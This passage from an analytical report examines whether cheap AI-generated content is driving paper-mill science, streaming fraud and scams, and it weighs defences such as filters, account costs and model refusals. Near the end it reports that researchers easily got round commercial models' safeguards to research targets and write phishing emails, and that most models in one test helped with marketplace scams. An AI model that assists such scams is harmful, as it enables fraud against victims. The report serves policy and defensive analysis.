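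For nine datasets, the number of papers in 2025 was above the forecast range. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers that year, up from 7,655 in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. A forecast based on nine yearly figures is rough, but a simpler comparison gives almost the same excess. The number of papers mentioning genomics, which the researchers used as a control, grew by a factor of 1.4 over the same period. If the total for the nine datasets had grown at that rate, there would have been about 12,300 fewer papers in 2025.

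The titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, an American database that includes death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% by 2025. Many of the papers report an association between a complicated illness and a single measurement. This approach easily produces false discoveries, because somebody who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold will get about 50 "significant" results and can write a paper on each.

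Spick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the papers came from a paper mill or from thousands of individuals who each had the same idea and used the same chatbot. They didn't review the papers one by one, so the excess of 11,577 isn't a count of fakes and may include good work, such as studies using new data that UK Biobank released during the period. Chinese institutions accounted for most of the growth, but papers using TriNetX, a network of hospital records, came largely from American medical schools.

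The timing also suggests that language models weren't the only cause. Publications using NHANES and two other datasets departed from their earlier trends in 2023, when many of the papers coming out must have been written before anyone had used ChatGPT for long. A template and ordinary statistical software would have been enough to start producing them. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) had already studied the NHANES papers more closely in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*. They found four formulaic papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in about the first nine months of 2024, as Ide and Nakayama (2026) recount in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*.

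### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references, which gives investigators something more specific to look for. In *Fabricated citations* (2026), Topaz, Roguin and Gupta checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. Their software compared the title in each reference with the record its identifier pointed to. A language model then screened out mismatches that looked like sloppy formatting, and the software searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them.

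In 2023, about 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. In 2025 it was 1 in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was 1 in 277. That's roughly a tenfold rise. (The twelvefold rise that news reports quoted counts fake references, not papers with fake references.)

Three reviewers checked 500 entries and concluded that the software was right 91% of the time when it flagged a reference as fabricated. So about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. If those errors were spread evenly across all the papers, they would make up more than a third of the 2023 total but very little of the 2026 total, and the true increase would be steeper than the reported one.

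The team didn't measure how many fakes the software missed. The audit skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, a group likely to include many invented papers. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) described a materials science paper, outside the audit's scope, that cited invented work by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The reader found more than 300 other suspicious papers by searching for those two names together.

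A paper can contain a fabricated reference that nobody checked and still report real research. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by people who trusted a chatbot. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes two cases that look worse: a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were made up, and a pair of authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fake references between them. Topaz and colleagues thought the second case resembled the work of a paper mill.

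The audit also misses competent fraud, such as a paper mill's formulaic analysis of real NHANES data that cites real papers. Duplicated images are much stronger evidence against a particular paper, because different experiments can't produce the same picture. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers through shared images, and journals had retracted only about a third of them.

### Songs for an audience of bots

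A similar business exists in music, where each play of a song on a streaming service usually earns less than a cent. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made millions of dollars by using software to play songs that nobody was listening to.

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes calculations Smith made in October 2017. He had 1,040 fake accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, several times the price of a subscription.

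A song with millions of plays and no fans looks suspicious, so Smith had to spread the plays over a huge number of songs. In a 2018 email, he complained of needing "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". Neither borrowing a music publicist's catalogue nor offering other musicians fake plays for a fee provided enough.

So Smith turned to an AI music company, which agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the takings, whichever was more. At the minimum payment, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. Smith gave the songs random titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calvinistic Dust". The head of the music company called the product "instant music", and its quality hardly mattered because software was playing the songs.

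By February 2024, Smith was boasting of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per play. If there were 300,000 songs, each earned about $40. Making the content was the bottleneck here, but only because the streaming services were looking for songs with too many plays. Smith still had to pay for the accounts' subscriptions, and more than $1.3 million of the royalties went onto debit cards in false names to cover them.

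Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and in October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to pay back $8 million.

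Streaming services divide a share of their revenue among everybody whose songs get played, so Smith's $8 million came out of money that other musicians would have received. The defence argued that the scheme had no real impact on them, and the loss to any one musician was probably too small to notice. These small losses help explain how the scheme could run from 2017 to 2024, even though a distributor first questioned Smith about suspicious plays in March 2018. Cooke calls it the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. A single conviction is not much of a deterrent, though industry groups hope that a prison term will change how people see the risk.

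### Who bears the cost of each remedy

**Removing journals from indexes** hurts paper mills, because their customers are paying for a paper in an indexed journal. But Scopus and Web of Science each drop only around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish mill papers. Brokers can also adapt quickly, as ARDA did by moving to other journals. Honest authors can't move a paper once it is out, and may lose credit for good work because of what else the journal published.

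**Checking authors' identities** would catch invented people, and checking reviewers' identities would stop paper mills from reviewing their own papers. The burden would fall mainly on journals, and on researchers without a university email address or an established record. These checks would do little about bought authorship, because a mill's customers are real people with real jobs. Making authors explain late changes to the author list, as the *Journal of Global Health* now does, is a better way to target that trade. It addresses the author places that mills sell after acceptance, when they are worth most, though mills could still sell places earlier for less.

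**Restricting access to data** is what Spick and colleagues recommend, together with making researchers register their analyses in advance. Their own figures are a reason to doubt that access rules alone would do much:

| Dataset | Access | Papers in 2025 relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TriNetX | Institutional licence | 8.0 |
| CHARLS (ageing in China) | Application | 2.9 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | Credentials | 2.3 |
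| gnomAD (genetic variants) | Open | 1.1 |
| GTEx (gene activity) | Open | 1.0 |
| TCGA (cancer genomes) | Open | 0.8 |

These six were chosen to illustrate the point, and open datasets such as FAERS also grew very fast. Still, requiring an application evidently didn't protect CHARLS. It might work better to require applicants to name their planned analysis and to give each application a number that journals can look up. But this would slow down every honest user, particularly those at small institutions with nobody to handle the paperwork.

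Ide and Nakayama report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider papers based on NHANES alone. Frontiers had good reason, since NHANES submissions to its journals rose from 56 in January 2023 to 286 in a later month (Mainous, 2025, *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*). A ban like this puts almost no burden on the publisher, and mills can move to another dataset, but a student with a good question and no money for new data loses a place to publish.

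**Checking references automatically** is the cheapest and least unfair of the listed remedies. An honest author whose reference is wrongly flagged only has to show that the cited paper exists. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. However, a paper mill can run the same check and correct its references before submitting, and journals would then lose a useful warning sign.

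There is more disagreement about what to do with papers that are already published. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the audit. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions. The stricter rule would make authors more careful, but it would probably punish more careless authors than fraudulent ones.

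### Five papers and a video

Computer scientists face a different problem with correct papers whose authors don't understand them. *Explaining the New Policies* describes how STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, plans to deal with this in 2027. The organisers say AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the field. They feared having too many papers to discuss properly, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions. They had seen submissions to another conference, ICLR, rise from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

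Each person may now be listed as an author on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and include the authors' names, and authors must disclose substantial use of AI. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work on camera.

The cap is a sensible way to limit one enthusiast with a good model and a free month, but it would hardly affect a paper mill, which sells each paper to different people. Even with the cap, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 and above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers expected. There might have been more without the cap, but nobody can tell from one year.

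Making the video takes more work for the people it is meant to discourage. Somebody who knows the proof can record a talk in an afternoon, but anyone else has to learn it first. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the talk, but allow them to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Relying so heavily on how well people speak could count against nervous speakers and those who aren't fluent in English, although STOC's *Call for Papers* lets authors ask for exceptions.

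An author can also read out a script that a model wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. Live questioning would be much harder to fake, but it would shift the work back to reviewers. Even at 15 minutes per paper with one reviewer, questioning would take more than 400 hours for 1,665 papers.

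## What recorded losses show

If cheap generation lets scammers reach new victims, more people should lose money, a larger share of losses should be small, and more victims should come from groups and languages that scammers used to ignore. If writing the message was never the main cost, attempts should rise faster than losses. Official figures allow only a partial test, because they mostly cover complaints and money lost, and hardly anyone counts attempts.

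### What Americans reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and losses of $20.877 billion, about $20,700 per complaint. Losses rose 26% from the previous year, and complaints rose 17% from 859,532 in 2024, a figure reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

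| Crime type | Complaints 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Loss per complaint 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |
| Extortion | 48,223 | 86,415 | 89,129 | $1,552 | $1,657 | $1,374 |
| Romance | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |
| Investment | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |

The phishing figures fit neither prediction, and they probably reflect changes in reporting more than changes in crime. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in two years, while complaints from everyone else fell by half. Different people probably started reporting, or the FBI started sorting complaints differently, since phishers can't have changed their targets that much. Complaints are also a poor count of attempts, because most people who get a phishing email just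 delete it.

Extortion in 2025 looks a little more like the second prediction, since complaints rose 3% and losses fell 14%. Romance complaints barely changed in 2024 and then rose 29% in 2025, but the average loss also rose, so there is no sign of scammers moving to victims who lose smaller sums.

Investment fraud figures give the first prediction some support. The FBI puts each complaint under only one crime type, so it probably counts many romance-baiting scams as investment fraud. Investment fraud complaints rose 52% in 2025 and losses rose 32%. Among people who were under 60 or gave no age, complaints rose 46% but losses rose only 8%, so the average loss fell from about $123,000 to $91,500, which is still a large sum for most people. The average includes complainants who lost nothing, so more reports from people who spotted the scam in time would also lower it.

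The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, separates people who lost money from people who only reported an attempt. In 2024 the number of fraud reports stayed about the same, but the share of people reporting a loss rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose 25%. This means there were about 40% more victims, each losing about 11% less on average, as the first prediction implies. However, Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026) gives a 15% rise in reports for 2025, from 2.6 million to roughly 3 million, and a 27% rise in losses.

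The evidence that scammers are reaching people they used to ignore is weaker. People aged 60 or over made 23% of investment complaints in 2025, up from 16% in 2023, but older people with savings were always attractive targets. The FBI doesn't break its figures down by language. It warned in November 2025 about criminals targeting Chinese speakers in the United States, but one warning doesn't show that criminals weren't targeting them before.

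### The 2% of complaints that mention AI

In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, and their losses totalled $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Their average loss was about $39,900, roughly twice the $20,300 for other complaints.

Losses per complaint are about twice as high when the complaint mentions AI, but most of that gap comes from the type of crime rather than from AI itself. Investment fraud accounts for 19% of the complaints that mention AI and 7% of the rest.

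| | Mentions AI | Doesn't mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud, loss per complaint | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Everything else, loss per complaint | $14,500 | $13,000 |
| All complaints | $39,900 | $20,300 |

If investment fraud were equally common among complaints that mention AI and those that don't, the average loss would be about $23,600 for complaints that mention AI, 16% higher than for the rest. Even that gap could come from differences between the victims.

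The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. The label could therefore include somebody who paid into a fake AI trading fund, even if a person wrote every message, but would miss somebody who spent a month talking to a chatbot without realising it. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%) mentioned AI. If models wrote 14% of such emails, as the Barracuda study estimated for April 2025, about 3,500 of the complaints would involve AI.

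The FBI recorded $632 million in losses from investment complaints that mentioned AI, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud. It says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would look the same if scammers had rarely used AI. The FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so we can't identify a trend yet.

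### Britain's bank figures

British banks count only cases where somebody lost money, so their figures are better for this purpose. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates unauthorised fraud, where a criminal uses someone's card or account, from authorised fraud, where the victim is tricked into making the payment. A reasonable baseline is 2022, the last year before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

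| Authorised fraud | Cases 2022 | Cases 2025 | Average loss 2022 | Average loss 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 3,649 | 6,335 | £8,600 | £6,200 |
| Investment | 10,085 | 14,893 | £11,300 | £14,900 |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | 117,170 | 175,809 | £572 | £672 |
| Posing as the police or a bank | 16,948 | 6,016 | £6,500 | £9,200 |
| Posing as the victim's boss | 432 | 197 | £31,000 | £28,400 |

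Romance fraud matches the first prediction, with 74% more cases and a smaller average loss. But cases were already growing by about 25% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 20% a year afterwards, so language models may have sustained the growth but didn't speed it up.

Investment and purchase fraud also had more victims, but the average loss rose. Fraud by people posing as the victim's boss fell by more than half, although well-written, tailored emails should help this kind of fraud as much as any other. UK Finance thinks warnings and checks at the time of payment have helped reduce frauds that redirect a payment. In the United States, complaints about business email compromise rose 15% between 2023 and 2025. The same models are available in both countries, so the price of writing an email doesn't explain the difference.

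The average loss from unauthorised card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and there were 11% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. But the average had already fallen to about £204 in 2022, so more than four-fifths of the drop came before ChatGPT was released. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to extra security checks, and says criminals get round those checks by tricking people into giving up one-time passcodes.

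The best evidence for the second prediction comes from BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection and co-wrote a foreword to the report. It recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Across the industry, authorised fraud cases rose 7% and losses rose 19%. If the figures are comparable, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about a third, and the money taken per attempt fell by about 27%. Attackers whose costs per attempt fell by more than 27% would still take more for each pound spent than before. BioCatch may also have become better at spotting attempts, which would raise its count without any change in what criminals did.

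British figures for 2025 also follow a rule change. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud within certain limits, which gives victims more reason to report and banks more reason to stop payments. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review that found the policy had reduced losses in its first year, even though UK Finance's figures show them rising. UK Finance counts more kinds of payment, including transfers abroad, which the new rules don't cover and on which losses rose 40% in 2025.

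Revisions can also create or erase a trend. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, citing the previous edition, reported that authorised fraud cases fell 20% in 2024. The 2026 edition shows a fall of less than half a percent for the same year.

There is little data for 2026 so far. Open Banking (2026) reports that in the first quarter, the average fraud loss on payments people make from their bank accounts through other companies' apps fell to £676, while cases became more frequent. This fits the first prediction, but the data cover only three months and a small part of the payment system, and firms said fraud was growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

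### Crypto scams that bought AI tools

Public cryptocurrency records also show some of what scammers buy. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Burns Koven of the tracing company Chainalysis told the US Senate that scams with visible payments to Chinese AI vendors took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. The vendors sell face-swapping software, faked video and language models. Scams that paid them also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others.

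The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes this as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations, and bigger ones have more money to spend on tools. It also has no count of the people each scam contacted, so these figures can't show whether the scams with AI tools persuaded a larger share of them.

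Suppose AI tools make no difference to how much a scam takes, and that 900 small scams take $500,000 each and 100 large ones take $5 million each. If 5% of the small scams and 60% of the large ones buy AI tools, the buyers take $3.07 million on average and the others take $0.70 million. That is almost exactly the gap Chainalysis found.

The testimony gives good reason to suspect this. By the same kind of comparison, scam operations that bought phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. A small scammer is very unlikely to multiply their income by 688 by buying a phishing kit, and professional operations presumably buy all these things.

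AI could still be helping. Burns Koven points out that many scammers pay for AI tools in ordinary ways that Chainalysis can't see, so the comparison group probably includes many AI users. If the tools work, the measured gap would understate their effect. A better study would track each operation's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare it with operations of the same size that hadn't bought anything yet. Even then, some operations might buy the tools because they were already expanding.

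Chainalysis's other figures don't show a shift to smaller losses. Investment Executive reports that the average scam loss in Chainalysis's data rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Chainalysis expects its total for 2025 to exceed $17 billion, and scammers received over $12 billion in each of the past five years. The total therefore can't have grown nearly as fast as the average, which implies that the number of payments fell.

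### Unreported losses and a few very large ones

Most fraud victims never report their losses. The FTC has estimated that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about 16 times the reported amount. For older adults alone, Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives a range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, compared with $2.4 billion reported.

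When so few victims report, a small change in the reporting rate can greatly change the number of complaints. An increase from 10% of victims reporting to the FBI in 2024 to just under 12% in 2025 would be enough to produce the 17% rise in complaints. People are probably also less likely to report losing $50 than losing their savings, so the small losses that the first prediction is about are the most likely to go unrecorded.

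Scaling up the reported figures doesn't solve this. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion or more for 2024. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises the Federation's update for 2025, which puts the total at $148.2 billion and fraud that used AI at $6.3 billion. Both 2025 figures are about seven times the FBI's, so the Federation seems to have used one multiplier for everything. The $6.3 billion is therefore not new evidence of how often scammers use AI.

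A few very large losses also dominate the totals. About a million Americans reported imposter scams to the FTC in 2025, and roughly four in five of them lost nothing, according to Quartz (2026). Reported losses totalled $3.5 billion, so those who lost money lost about $17,500 on average, though the median was $700. Fox Business reports that losses above $100,000 made up about 68% of the money older Americans reported losing.

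A large increase in the number of people losing small amounts could go unnoticed in the loss totals. If 100,000 more people each lost $100 and all of them reported it to the FBI, complaints would rise by 10%, but total losses would rise by only 0.05%, the same as if one more person had lost $10 million.

### Data that would separate the two predictions

A consistent count of attempts would help most. Phone companies and messaging apps could run the same detection software on a sample of messages from several years, so that improvements in the software didn't look like growth in crime. If attempts rose tenfold and the number of victims barely changed, something other than the cost of writing messages would be limiting how many people scammers defraud.

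Counting victims properly requires asking a random sample of people every year whether they lost money to a scam, how much they lost, and in what language the scammer approached them. If 2% of people lose money in a typical year, a survey would need about 14,000 people each year to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%, and many more to compare small language groups.

Those language groups could provide the clearest test, because models learned to write some languages well much later than others. Suppose speakers of a small language use the same banks and apps as their neighbours. If the cost of writing scams in their language used to protect them, their losses should rise faster than their neighbours' soon after models become fluent in it. If the main limit on scammers is getting the money out, these speakers might receive far more scam messages without losing much more money.

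Victims may not know whether they talked to a machine, but investigators could find out by examining computers seized from scam compounds. These may hold both the conversations and the software that drafted the replies. Investigators could then compare how many targets each worker handled, and how many of those targets paid, with and without a language model.

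## Defences that filter messages or make sending costlier

Stopping a message before it arrives keeps it from frightening or persuading anyone. This matters most for harms that a refund can't repair, such as a teenager's fear over a faked image. Banks can sometimes recover a stolen payment, but only after the scam has worked. Stopping attempts early also spares the many people who would never have paid from dealing with the messages.

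Some early defences lower p, the actual success rate, and others raise p*, the rate the attacker needs to break even. Filters mostly lower p. The four-cent personalised email in the earlier example breaks even if 1 in 25,000 leads to a $1,000 payment. If a filter blocks 90% of these emails, 1 in 2,500 of those that arrive must succeed for the attacker to break even. Raising the blocked share from 90% to 99% cuts successes tenfold again, as does raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

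A bulk spammer can respond by sending ten times as many emails, at ten times the cost, but an attacker who wants to get into one company soon runs out of people to write to.

### What filters can still recognise

An email filter can compare each new message with ones that people have already reported. If a spammer sends a million identical emails, the filter can use reports of the first 1,000 to block the other 999,000. If a language model writes each email separately, the filter can learn very little from the first 1,000 about the wording of the rest.

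Spammers varied their wording long before language models, so the big mail services already check much more than an email's text. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter on phishing emails before and after a model had reworded them. The filter's accuracy fell only from 96.8% to 94.3%, but the number of phishing emails it missed rose from 11 to 41. Simpler text classifiers did worse, with some catching only 87% of the reworded emails. Bad English is also a less useful warning sign now, since Barracuda found that model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors.

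Even if every email is worded differently, each has to be sent from a domain and usually links to a website. A model can write a million different emails cheaply, but a million web domains at $1 each would cost $1 million. If a domain lasts for 100 emails before filters block it, it adds one cent to the cost of each, which matches the estimate by Heiding and colleagues. Filters can therefore raise p*, as well as lower p, by blocking domains sooner. If they blocked each domain after ten emails, sending would cost ten cents per email, a personalised email would cost 13 cents in total, and p* would rise from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 7,700.

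New senders also deserve more suspicion than old ones. According to an article on the internet-infrastructure site CircleID, a computer that has just started sending email is over 95% likely to be sending spam, though that figure dates from when botnets sent much of the world's spam. Blocking every new sender would be unfair to small businesses sending their first emails, and attackers can avoid suspicion by stealing an account with years of honest use. Even so, these signals don't depend on an email's wording. The filter at the German university missed nearly all the tailored emails, but checking for reused sender names could have caught them.

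### Asking a language model to judge each email

Language models can also be used to detect phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues tested this on 381 emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing without flagging any legitimate emails. It caught every phishing email written by an expert or a model, but only 81% of ordinary phishing. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing.

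The false-alarm result is much weaker than it sounds, because only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. A model that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate email would still have about a 15% chance of classifying all 18 correctly.

In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) translated 170 legitimate emails into three other languages. The table gives the share that each model wrongly flagged as phishing.

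| Model | English | Average of Bangla, Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Translation may have made some of these emails read oddly, so the rates could be lower for emails that people originally wrote in those languages. But if the gap is real, speakers of languages that scammers are only now starting to use would also have the worst filters.

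A separate test used 200 English emails, 10% of them phishing. Depending on the model and its instructions, between 34% and 84% of the emails flagged were phishing. In most inboxes, the share of phishing is much lower than 10%. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, with about 23,000 employees, receives 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Its example assumes that 15,000 of the remaining 15 million, or 1 in 1,000, are malicious. A model that caught all 15,000 but wrongly flagged 2.4% of the others would also flag about 360,000 legitimate emails a month, or 16 per employee.

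Checking all 15 million emails would cost $45,000 to $135,000 a month at Heiding and colleagues' prices of $3 to $9 per thousand. It makes more sense to use the model only on emails that already look doubtful, such as those from new senders. If those were 2% of the total, the cost would fall to between $900 and $2,700 a month, and the false alarms to about 7,200. The false alarms would also do less harm if the filter added a warning instead of deleting the email.

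Models do somewhat better on phishing websites, where they can analyse the address, code and a screenshot together. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), GPT caught 94% of phishing sites. It wrongly flagged 2.9% of legitimate sites and gave an uncertain result for another 22% of them. Gemini caught 90% of phishing sites and wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate ones.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5 and found that newer models are good at detecting phishing emails. Their results depended on whether they were given technical details as well as the text, and they had trouble separating spam from legitimate email. There may be no way to fix the trouble with spam, because people disagree about which newsletters count as spam.

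An attacker can also test a draft on the same model and rewrite it until it passes, for less than a cent per check. A suspicious sender address is harder to fix. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude often gave the address as its reason for suspecting an email, so it was partly relying on the same evidence as an ordinary filter.

### Computational postage and the trouble with it

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an obvious remedy is to charge for it. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before the recipient's computer would accept the email. Somebody who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice a ten-second puzzle, but it would limit a spammer's computer to 8,640 emails a day.

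In Hashcash, Adam Back's later version of the puzzle, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, and runs them through a function that produces a scrambled string of binary digits. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. Each extra zero required doubles the average number of tries. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation, and the sender can't reuse that answer for anyone else.

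Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per email. If three emails in 100,000 led to a sale, that came to $33 per sale, which a seller of fake pills could easily afford. At that price, a spammer could earn the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle had to take at least 43 seconds per email to keep the spammer from sending more.

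Spammers could also use other people's computers without paying. If they controlled a million computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, which required a puzzle lasting almost six minutes. That limit was only about four times the 60 or so legitimate emails an average computer already sent each day, not counting mailing lists. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that their limits would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of legitimate users, because people tend to send email in bursts.

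Charging real money has a similar problem. In their slides, Laurie and Clayton calculated that a charge of one cent per email would total $91 billion a year.

Back objected that they had ignored the option of requiring senders to solve a puzzle only for the first message to a new contact. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the calculations but said it would bring many complications. Others proposed making the puzzle easier for senders with a good record. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the original scheme unusable.

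### What one more cent would do

The table adds one cent to the cost of each attempt in five of the earlier examples. For the two kinds of conversation, the cent covers the whole conversation.

| Attempt | Cost before | Attacker keeps, per success | p* before | p* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spam | $0.00008 | $49 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Bulk sextortion email | $0.0001 | $577 | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 57,000 |
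| Marketplace scam run by a model | $0.015 | $35 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Personalised phishing email | $0.04 | $1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four-week romance scam run by a model | $2.24 | $5,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 2,200 |

A charge of one cent per email would make both kinds of bulk spam unprofitable. The 2018 sextortion emails brought in about $1,200 per million, and sending a million would cost $10,100 with the charge. But it would barely affect tailored emails and long conversations, the attempts that language models have made much cheaper. An extra cent per email won't make an attacker go back to paying a person $2.40 to write each one.

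Charging for every message would affect romance scams more. At 40 messages a day, four weeks of conversation would cost an extra $11.20, and p* would rise from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 370. But an ordinary person who sends 40 messages a day would pay $12 a month.

### Verified accounts, registered senders and rate limits

The closest equivalents to postage today add a cost to each account instead of each message. A messaging app may ask for a phone number or an identity document, and a phone company may make businesses register before they send texts in bulk. Many services also limit how much a new account can send. If an account costs A dollars and sends N messages before the service closes it, the account adds A / N dollars to the cost of each message. Verification raises A, while rate limits and quick blocking reduce N.

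Charging for verified accounts targets scammers much better than charging postage on each message. If an account costs $2 and a scammer sends 200 messages from it, each message costs a cent. An honest user who sends ten messages a day for five years pays about a hundredth of a cent per message. The scammer therefore pays about 90 times as much per message, whereas a factor of only four to eight separated normal use from the limits Laurie and Clayton needed.

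A limit on new contacts also comes close to Back's idea of charging only for introductions, because it doesn't affect people messaging their friends. But a limit does little if accounts are cheap. The worker in Myanmar who targeted about 50,000 people in a month would have needed only 84 accounts under a limit of 20 new contacts a day. At $10 each, those accounts would add less than two cents per target. For the limit to add a dollar per target, each account would have to cost about $600, or the service would have to close each $10 account after ten contacts.

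Scammers can also use stolen accounts, as spammers once used hijacked computers. Stricter registration makes these accounts more valuable and burdens small charities and people without identity documents. People can similarly get around per-person limits, such as STOC's cap on conference papers, if others lend them their names.

### Refusals and bans by model providers

Companies that run language models can refuse to write a scam or close the scammer's account. This looked like a strong defence in 2023. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023) aimed to detect phishing requests before a model answered them, and noted that running a model locally required significant hardware, time and expertise.

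Refusals haven't been very reliable since then. Heiding and colleagues got round the safeguards on several commercial models fairly easily, and none ever refused to research a target. Refusals are unreliable partly because a phishing email may differ from an honest invitation only in where the link goes. If 1 in 10,000 requests for help with an email came from a scammer, a provider that wrongly refused 1% of honest requests would turn away about 100 honest users for every scammer it stopped.

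Account bans also work through A / N. If a new account costs $20 and the provider closes it after 1,000 emails, each email costs two cents more, and p* for the four-cent email rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 17,000. If the provider closes it after 100 emails, p* rises to about 1 in 4,200. A downloadable model, whose developer can't ban users, would then be much cheaper. In Czybik and colleagues' study, downloadable models researched and wrote personalised emails for three cents each, so refusals and bans can't push the cost of such emails far above that.

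Refusals by commercial models can still deny attackers the best writing. In the German experiment, a human expert's messages got more than twice the click rate of those written by downloadable models. If the best commercial models now write as well as that expert, keeping scammers from using them would reduce clicks by more than half. This benefit will shrink as downloadable models improve. It also depends on every good commercial model refusing, and in the marketplace-scam test only one of ten refused every time.

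Providers can also see a whole operation at once, as OpenAI did with the romance-baiting group. A ban may do more good if the provider also warns the messaging app or bank involved.

### Whether training helps people spot phishing

Some messages will always get through, so many employers train staff to recognise them. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial with 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trial.

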